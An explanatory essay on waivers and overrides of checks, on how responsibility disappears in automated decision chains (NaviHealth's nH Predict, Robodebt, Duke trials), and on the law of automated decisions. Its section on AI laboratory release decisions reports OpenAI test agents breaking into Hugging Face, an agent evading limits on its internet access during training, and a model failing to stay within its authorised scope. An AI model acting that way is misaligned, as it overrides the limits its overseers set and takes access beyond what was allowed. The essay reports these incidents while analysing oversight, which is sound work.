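Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, experts normally validate a model, testing whether it works as intended, before a bank first uses it. An urgent business need may justify a kind of waiver that lets the bank use the model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

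Waivers of a safety constraint became routine before the Challenger accident. In 1985, after hot gas had damaged booster seals on an earlier flight, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which formally barred flights until someone had addressed the problem. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived the constraint for each flight that followed. The Rogers Commission found that no system required every level of management to consider launch constraints and their waivers.

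At Citigroup, a change to a control's threshold acted as a waiver, though nobody called it one. The trading system suspended an order if a stock's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, a desk raised the trigger from 5% to 15%. This didn't overrule any single rejection, but it made every later one harder to trigger. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the incident 26 months later. During the incident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. If the change had expired every three months, somebody would have had to renew it about eight times before the mistaken order arrived.

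These failures suggest what a waiver should contain.

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact result and the step it may be used for | Keeps the waiver from spreading to later versions or larger commitments |
| The check that rejected it, and the original reasons | Lets senior people weigh an objection that others may have softened |
| Whether the check was wrong, or was right but the benefit justifies the risk | Shows whether to repair the check or to find someone to accept the risk |
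| The remaining risk, who would bear it and whether they agreed | Keeps people from accepting large risks on behalf of others without asking |
| Who overruled the check, who accepted the risk and who disagreed | Gives each decision an owner and preserves dissent |
| Limits on use and extra monitoring | Reduces the harm if the decision was a mistake |
| The date or event that ends the waiver | Stops a temporary exception from becoming the normal setting |
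| How to undo the step, and what evidence is still missing | Gives the organisation a way back |

The third entry is the easiest to leave out. If a simulator rejected a design because of a bug, the record should lead to someone fixing the simulator and running the design through it again. If the simulator was right that a part will overheat, the simulator doesn't need fixing, and somebody has to decide whether an overheating part is acceptable. A record that says only "Approved by management" doesn't show which of these happened.

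Architecture 2.0 includes a waiver record among the documents that a loop should leave behind, along with a log of rejected alternatives, the level of commitment and a plan for going back or gathering more evidence. An organisation can also use these records to follow up waived results and learn how often people were right to overrule a check. If one check accounts for most of the waivers and nearly all of them turn out well, the check probably needs repair. If they turn out badly, the organisation should give the power to grant waivers to somebody else.

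A full record takes time, which is a reason to require it only for steps where a mistake would matter. If every trivial exception needs eight entries, people will copy the text from the previous record.

### Release and pause decisions at AI laboratories

When a company decides whether to train, test and release a frontier AI model, most of the five roles fall inside the company. OpenAI set them out in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The board may reverse that decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this arrangement may have changed.

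Under the 2025 text, the advisory group lacks rejection authority, because the chief executive can release a model against its advice. The person who overrules the group and accepts the risk therefore has a strong interest in going ahead, as head of the company that wants the release. Only the board has authority over the chief executive, and it has to learn of the disagreement in time to act.

OpenAI has nevertheless stopped its own work several times in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's September account, *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that the company ordered a broader pause in September, after an agent evaded limits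 on its internet access during training. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. If the 2025 allocation of roles still applied, the final call belonged to its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. The pauses are good evidence that a rejection can hold inside the company even when it delays a flagship product. They are weaker evidence of how long a rejection would hold under pressure, because OpenAI also decides when to lift them. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so restarting depends on the proposer's own confidence.

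In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed itself to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can see problems that would be hidden from an outside tester. But the evaluator could veto a release only if the company promised not to release a model without the evaluator's agreement. Somebody would also have to be able to enforce that promise, because a company can revise a pledge it made on its own.

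The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors usually examine whether controls exist and work. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, for example, banks' internal auditors assess whether the bank controls its models rigorously and follows its own policies, and generally don't repeat the testing. An auditor with a similar role could report that a laboratory had ignored its own safety test, but would need further power to stop the release. The company could give its board committee that power. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but the accord itself gives no official the legal power to halt a release.

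So neither the pledges nor the accord would let an outsider block a release against a company's will. The nearest thing to an outside veto at OpenAI came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When they agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in October 2025, the terms included a board-level safety committee that can halt a release. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and outsiders can only press it to act unless a statute gives them more power.

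### Should anyone on the spot be able to lift a block?

The strongest reason to allow an override is that checks reject correct results, sometimes for reasons their designers never foresaw. Citigroup's mistaken order was meant to be a sale that hedged a position the firm was taking on for a client. The price feed was down that morning, so a hard block on the basket's value that rejected orders when prices were missing would have stopped the desk from selling even the correct $58 million basket. The firm would have carried the risk until somebody repaired the feed.

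An override is worth allowing if the people who use it can tell false rejections from sound ones. Let F be the number of correct results that a check rejects and T the number of wrong ones. Suppose that people with the power to overrule release a share a of the correct results and a share b of the wrong ones. With B and L as before, the power does more good than harm if

a × F × B > b × T × L

or, rearranged,

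a / b > (T × L) / (F × B)

In the invented example of the 10,000 orders, the check stops 495 correct orders (F) and 95 wrong ones (T). If a wrong order does 100 times as much harm as a correct one does good, a must be at least 19 times b, or overrides will do more harm than good. A person who releases 80% of the correct orders can therefore release only about four of the wrong ones. If a person dismisses every warning, a and b are both 1, and a hard block would be far better, even though it would also stop the 495 correct orders.

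The people best able to meet this condition have information that the check lacks, enough time to use it and nothing to gain from a particular answer. Seniority doesn't guarantee any of these. The managers who reversed the engineers' advice against launching Challenger were senior and had most of an evening to decide, but they knew less about the seals than the engineers and were under pressure from a customer. A temperature limit that nobody on that evening's call could waive would have kept the shuttle on the ground. It might also have delayed some flights that would have gone well, but a launch can usually wait for warmer weather.

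Some blocks, though, should allow an immediate override. Requiring a pharmacist's approval to open a locked medicine cabinet is usually a sensible safeguard, but if a patient's heart stops at night, a nurse should be able to open it at once. The system should record the override automatically, and somebody should review it the next day. The override is justified because waiting could do more harm than most mistakes, and because the nurse can see the patient's condition, which the lock cannot detect.

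The PRA defines a "hard" block as one that an individual trader can't override, so somebody else may still be able to change the limit. It therefore matters who can lift a block and how quickly. When a result is so far outside the normal range that it is almost certainly a mistake, the rule can be that nobody may lift the block that day, as with the $4 billion basket limit. F is close to zero in such cases, so an override would let through almost no correct results.

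With a soft block at $100 million and a hard block at $4 billion, a trader could still confirm a mistaken $3.9 billion basket, nearly three times what Citigroup actually sold, unless a single-stock limit caught it. Orders between those limits may well be legitimate, so a lower hard block would stop too many of them. A second person who doesn't profit from the trade could check them in a minute or two by asking what the trader meant to sell.

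A company releasing an AI model can usually wait a few days for someone outside the project to examine a failed safety test. Waiting may lose customers to a rival, but the company may be unable to recall the model once others have copied it. The exception is an urgent repair to a model already in use, where holding back the new version could leave a dangerous fault in place. Even then, the company can often switch off the affected feature during the examination.

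## How does an automated loop hide who decided?

British regulators could tell who had let Citigroup's mistaken order through, because one trader typed the number, dismissed the warnings and clicked "OK". Most automated decisions involve more people, each doing a smaller, more routine part.

Suppose a town council decides how much help an elderly man gets at home. A model estimates from past cases that he needs 11 hours a week, and a clerk copies this into his file. Under the council's rule, nobody gets more than the estimate without a special request, so a caseworker cuts his help from 16 hours to 11. A manager approves the caseworker's list of 200 such changes.

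When the man's daughter complains, the firm that built the model tells her it only supplies estimates. The clerk only entered a figure, the caseworker followed the rule, and the manager approved what the caseworker recommended. The official who wrote the rule says it allows exceptions. All five are telling the truth, but she still doesn't know who took away the five hours.

The estimate also becomes more rigid at each step. The model may have produced a range of 7 to 15 hours, but the file has room for only one number. The rule turns that number into a limit, and the manager's list shows only whether the caseworker stayed within it. The manager therefore has the least information about who needs an exception, despite having the most power to make one.

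Any of the five could have changed the outcome, so each decided part of it, and none can accurately say that someone else made the whole decision.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a US health news site, traced a real chain of this kind in a 2023 series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health programme for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired the company NaviHealth to manage this kind of care.

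NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and finds similar people in a database of six million past patients. It uses their records to estimate how long the new patient will stay. It estimated 16.6 days for Walter. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed severe pain and that she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her savings, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

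The estimate reflects how long past patients stayed, not how long they needed care. Some may have left because they ran out of money or had family to look after them, the physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT. An average is also too short for anyone sicker than the average patient.

STAT's reporting on NaviHealth shows why nobody in the chain had to regard a denial as their own.

| Part of the chain | What it contributed | Who else seemed to decide |
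|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | An expected length of stay and a target date for leaving | The company called it a guide and said that it didn't determine coverage |
| Case manager | Patient records, and a recommendation to continue or deny | A physician made the final call |
| Supervisor | Pressure to keep stays close to the estimates | The target covered a whole caseload, not a particular patient |
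| Physician reviewer | The decision to deny | The file came from the case manager, with the estimate in it |

Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the decision. In 2021, other employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In Walter's case, the physician, a NaviHealth medical director, cited the software's figure of 16.6 days when he or she asserted, two days before the denial, that Walter no longer qualified.

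UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020, so it wasn't involved in Walter's case. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the software's projection, and narrowed the margin to less than 1% in 2023. Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, and Lynch said the company fired her partly for missing it. NaviHealth said the target was one of several measures and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

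A target for a whole caseload still restricts what a case manager can do for one patient. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, each with an estimated stay of 17 days. That is 459 days in total, so a 1% target allows about four and a half extra days. If one patient needs ten more days, the others have to leave a total of more than five days early. The 3% target would have allowed nearly 14 extra days.

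The documents are good evidence that the targets existed. The evidence of how strictly managers enforced them is weaker, because it comes from a few former employees, most of whom are anonymous and one of whom was fired.

### What the insurer told the court

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over these denials, describes a different chain. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover a patient, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who examines it individually. Only medical directors deny care, and the memorandum says they do so without relying on nH Predict. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

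This is a good design on paper, since a nurse can approve treatment but only a physician can refuse it. But according to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. The software can therefore affect how often someone considers ending payment, even if no physician ever sees its estimate.

Timing matters because each review can wrongly end payment. If that happens one time in ten, a patient who goes through four reviews has about a 34% chance of wrongly losing payment at some point. Reviews can also continue after a patient wins an appeal. Gary Bent, a retired professor recovering from brain surgery, overturned two denials in July 2022, but a third came a few days later and he lost that appeal. The outside body that heard his appeals could reverse a denial but couldn't stop NaviHealth from issuing another.

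UnitedHealth also told the court that thousands of employees, including coordinators and physicians, are involved in decisions to issue denial notices, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). This is consistent with its claim that only physicians deny care, because a person can be involved in a decision without making it. But a patient's family would have to ask that many people to find out who decided.

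The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. It is unclear from the increase alone how much the software contributed, because NaviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* recounts that the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone the software affected in the same way. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the case now depends on who made them.

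On 9 March 2026 the District Court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also name the people who developed it and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and hand over records of coordinators' pay, evaluation and discipline. It doesn't have to disclose the source code. The plaintiffs needed this court order to get the records that would show whether physicians actually made the decisions they signed.

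No court has ruled on whether the software replaced physicians. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations and notes that the court hasn't certified a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota postponed one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

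### Robodebt

At NaviHealth, a person made the final decision about each patient, but Australia's government took people out of most individual decisions when it automated welfare debt recovery in the scheme known as Robodebt. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, reconstructs what happened.

The scheme compared the income people reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with the tax office's annual income figures. When the two didn't match, the software could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year of work, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so the software calculates that they were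 overpaid.

Before Robodebt, officers investigated such mismatches themselves and could obtain pay records from employers. Under the automated scheme, the person who received the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply, the software could raise the debt from the average alone. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's height. The government unlawfully claimed roughly A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

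People had decided to use averaging, but nobody had decided that a particular person owed a particular sum. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary. A different department, Human Services, ran the scheme, so it could say that the law was Social Services' responsibility, and Social Services could say that it didn't send the letters.

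In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. His rulings cancelled only the debts in those cases. The government didn't appeal or change the scheme, and other recipients couldn't cite the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The government didn't concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a federal court case.

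Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She identified the officials and ministers behind it because they had left emails, legal advice and cabinet papers, and because a royal commission can compel people to testify. A person wrongly told they owe A$2,000 can't obtain those records or compel anyone to testify.

### The cancer trials at Duke

The chemotherapy trials that Baggerly and Coombes objected to enrolled 117 patients at Duke University in North Carolina. The two outside statisticians started finding errors in the formulas behind the trials in 2006 and published a first critique in 2007, the year the trials began. Architecture 2.0 presents the case as one in which reviewers had no role in the process. The fuller history, in the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), is worse in one respect, because Duke did give reviewers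 a role and then withheld the evidence from them.

In autumn 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes had published a longer critique, Duke stopped enrolling patients and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly and Coombes sent Duke a report of new errors. The senior Duke scientist on the project objected that the report could bias the reviewers, and administrators didn't pass it on. The reviewers endorsed the methods, and the trials resumed in early 2010.

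Duke could point to the independent experts who had cleared the trials, while the experts could say they had judged what they were given. Enrolment stopped again in July 2010, after a newsletter, *The Cancer Letter*, reported that the lead researcher, Anil Potti, had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. The report succeeded where three years of statistical evidence had failed, because Duke's administrators could check a CV themselves. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had used false data.

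### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Philosophers and social scientists have three names for ways in which responsibility goes missing. People often use them interchangeably, but they describe different faults.

Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson would judge each official by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because that may punish someone who neither knew nor could have known, and he rejects blaming everybody equally, because that ignores the differences between them.

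In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias defined a responsibility gap as a shortage of control. A machine that learns can do harm that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it would be unfair to blame either of them. This leaves no candidates for responsibility, unlike the problem of many hands, where there are too many.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, but the operators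 believed it was shut because the light was off, and early accounts blamed them for the accident.

Robodebt is mainly a case of many hands. It isn't a responsibility gap, because simple arithmetic could have shown what averaging would do to a person with irregular work. The same is largely true of nH Predict. Its estimates may have been hard to explain, but a manager who requires staff to stay within 1% of them can predict that some patients will leave too early.

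NaviHealth's case managers come closest to being a crumple zone. They dealt with the families and, by their own account, could be punished for granting more days. The physicians are harder to excuse because they had the authority to keep a patient in care. They are responsible for the denials they issued, even if the people who set the targets are responsible too.

### Is there really a responsibility gap?

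Matthias's argument matters most for systems that are less predictable than these two. In outline it runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour and to change it.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can't always predict its behaviour.
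3. When it does harm that they couldn't have predicted, they aren't responsible.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, since it can't deserve blame or make amends.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility can't close. The second premise also covers many systems that stop learning before release, because a large model can surprise its makers without changing.

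One reply is that the argument overlooks organisations. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible if it forms judgements and acts on them. They discuss the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the operating company and suspended the certificates of two of the ship's officers, but the later manslaughter trial collapsed without a conviction. Holding the company responsible covers the responsibility that remains after everyone has answered for their own part.

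This settles who pays, but it may not change anyone's behaviour. Shareholders bear a company's fine, and the manager who set a harmful target may have already left with a bonus. After Robodebt, the government paid refunds and compensation from public money, including taxes paid by people who had received the debt letters.

Another reply is to dispute the first premise. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict when or whom it will bite, but is responsible for letting it loose in a playground. Developers likewise choose a system's training data, tests and limits, and when to release it. To be responsible, they need to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular event. Deborah Johnson (2015) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap would result from human choices, since nobody has to build or use a machine that no one can control.

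This seems right for most harm from automated pipelines, because a team that releases thousands of unexamined results knows that some will be wrong. But it doesn't fully answer Matthias's argument. A careful team may still encounter a kind of failure that nobody imagined, and control over the process is usually divided among dozens of developers, which raises the problem of many hands again.

The last reply is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connects them to the act. Someone would then always be responsible. Formal risk acceptance in the US military works similarly, except that the official accepts a hazard that engineers have already assessed.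 Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, the officer would accept responsibility for harms that nobody has described, without gaining any more control over the weapon.

If all three replies are partly right, the gap is small. It contains only harms of a kind nobody could reasonably have foreseen, caused by a system that people built and used carefully, when nobody had agreed to answer for the system. Even then, someone can owe compensation without deserving blame.

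### Does naming an owner help?

Architecture 2.0 proposes a test for whether a loop has hidden who made its decisions. When a bad result gets through, the record should show who set the aim, who accepted the simplifications, who trusted the evidence, who could have rejected the result, and who committed to it, and each answer has to be a person. People remain responsible even when several AI agents share the work, because someone still has to choose which agent can stop another and what happens when they all agree for the wrong reason.

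Here is how the public record answers the five questions for the two large cases.

| Question | nH Predict | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim? | The managers who set the targets for length of stay | Ministers and officials who wanted savings |
| Who accepted the simplifications? | Not publicly known; the court has ordered UnitedHealth to name the developers | Officials who approved averaging |
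| Who trusted the evidence? | Staff who used the estimates, though NaviHealth could point to no peer-reviewed study of their accuracy | Departments that had a legal warning on file |
| Who could reject the result? | Coordinators and physicians, under whatever pressure the targets created | For a single debt, the recipient with old payslips, or the tribunal |
| Who committed? | A physician, for each denial | Software, for most debts; the government, for the scheme |

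The questions separate the owner of a result from the owner of the rule behind it. A physician owned every denial at NaviHealth, so naming one person per decision would have changed nothing. Someone owned the target too, but their name wasn't on the patient's letter. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials owned the rule, but nobody owned the decision to raise most of the individual debts.

At Duke, the researchers had signed their papers and the administrators had signed off on the review, so the names were known. But the process lacked someone who had seen all the evidence and could keep the trials closed. Recording names therefore answers the fifth question but not the fourth.

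The main objection to naming an owner is that it can create a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Suppose a hospital makes a junior doctor the "accountable owner" of an automated discharge list. The doctor can't change the model, has a minute for each patient, and gets a call from a manager after every refusal. When a patient comes to harm, the hospital can blame the doctor. The people who chose the model and the staffing level are less likely to be blamed than before, and have less reason to fix either.

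The objection is right about powerless owners, and an organisation can recognise them by checking whether the named person has ever refused a result, whether the refusal held, and what happened to them afterwards. If a thousand results have gone through without a refusal, either the system makes very few errors or the owner can't say no. The organisation could find out which by adding a few results with known faults. It should also check whether the owner can change whatever causes the errors. The junior doctor could reasonably own the decision to keep a patient for another night, but somebody more senior has to own the model, the time allowed for each case and any target for discharges.

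The person who owns a decision may also leave. NaviHealth changed hands three times between 2015 and 2020. When STAT asked its founder, Tom Scully, about the denials, he defended the software as he had known it eight years earlier and said he had "no idea what United's doing". Becker's reports that UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024. Architecture 2.0 considers it an unsolved problem to keep a named owner for a decision after the original owner has left and the software has changed. A partial answer is to make each sign-off expire when the conditions it was given under change, so that a new model, target or employer requires someone to sign again.

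## Whose decision is it in law?

An organisation's record of who owns a decision doesn't bind a court. When someone challenges an automated result, judges and regulators apply their own tests and can reach surprising conclusions. They may treat a credit agency's score as the decision, even though a bank refused the loan, or accept a tax office's argument that its letter contained no decision.

### When the output counts as the decision

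Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to ask for human intervention, to put their case and to contest the decision.

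Article 22 is hard to apply when one company calculates a number and another acts on it. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers call it SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions, much as NaviHealth said of its length-of-stay estimates.

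The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also noted that under a narrower reading, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

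Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, so scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

The ruling depends on the finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out. The court set no threshold for reliance on a score. A lender that refuses 98% of people with low scores clearly relies on the score, but one that refuses 60% of them after reading their bank statements is much harder to classify. The legal status of a score therefore depends partly on how the agency's customers use it, which the agency may not know.

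If the invented town council from the previous section were in the EU, a court could treat the model's 11-hour estimate as the decision, because the council's rule turned it into a limit. The firm that built the model could then no longer answer the daughter by saying it only supplies estimates.

The Federal Court of Australia reached almost the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer typed some details into a template, and the software produced a letter that the officer didn't read before it went out. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and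 paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't decide again. All three appeal judges agreed that his was the natural reading of the letter, and that reading would have saved him about A$318,000. But two of them held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority, so in their view the letter was not a decision.

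The third judge, Justice Kerr, would have treated the office's letter as binding. He noted that government departments already relied on software for bulk decisions, and argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". In his view, the officer was in the same position as someone who dictates a letter, gets back a faulty version and signs it without checking. He doubted the majority's view that such cases would rarely arise. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stands.

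SCHUFA concerns when a person is entitled to protection from automation, whereas Pintarich concerns when an official has used a legal power. Under Pintarich, an agency can benefit from failing to read its own letters. The same reasoning might help someone who receives an unfavourable letter, since a demand that nobody decided to make may have no legal force. A statute can avoid the problem by treating a program's output as the agency's decision, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 does. Pintarich concerns only one power in tax law, and both sides accepted that using it required a decision.

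### When human involvement is real

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can avoid it by showing that a person took part in the decision. The affected person then loses the article's protections, including the right to contest the result. If a court counts a reviewer who does nothing as taking part, the affected person is worse off than if there had been no reviewer.

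Drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam for information about how it had decided to close their accounts for alleged fraud. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, Uber told the district court that software only flagged possible fraud. A specialist team then investigated, Uber said, and two of its members had to agree to close an account. In 2021 the court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

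On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers in three linked cases against Uber and a rival, Ola. Turner (2023), a lawyer who assisted the drivers, stresses that the court overturned the lower court's finding about human review. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that Uber said its staff in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but hadn't shown that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber could give no example or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

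The district court had relied on Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that people followed it and that it affected the outcome. On that basis, it found that three of the four account closures were solely automated, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. A company that wants its review to count as human involvement should therefore record what its reviewers examined and how often they overruled the software.

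The Ola case, which WageIndicator also summarises, involved less visible outputs, including a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver. The appeal court treated scores like these as automated decisions too. According to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court also held that companies can't use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision. In October 2023 Uber incurred €584,000 in penalty payments for failing to comply.

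The Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger penalty in August 2026, fining Uber €824,990,000. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, says that Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, without human intervention. Uber disputes this. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it said it had never automated permanent removals and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions, which can also cost drivers their income. Uber plans to appeal.

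The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

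The Act also makes automated decisions easier to use. The GDPR prohibits significant ones unless an exception applies, whereas the British rules mostly allow them unless they involve sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. More of the protection now comes after the decision, and a person who has lost a job or a loan has to ask for it.

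Regulators describe real human involvement in similar terms. EU guidelines from 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The UK regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, under revision since the Act passed, adds that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider other factors rather than routinely apply it. California's privacy regulations require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must follow the California rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

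None of these texts sets a minimum rate of disagreement or requires an organisation to test its reviewers with planted errors.

### What power the reviewer must have

The GDPR addresses whether a person was involved in a decision, and the EU's AI Act specifies in more detail what that person must be able to do. The Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

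| Article 14 must enable the overseer to | Example with a system that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do | Know that the provider never tested it on foreign degrees |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Read some applications before looking at the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of doing the job well |
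| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system | Interview an applicant whom the system ranked last |
| Interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt | Stop the ranking when everyone from one school scores zero |

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

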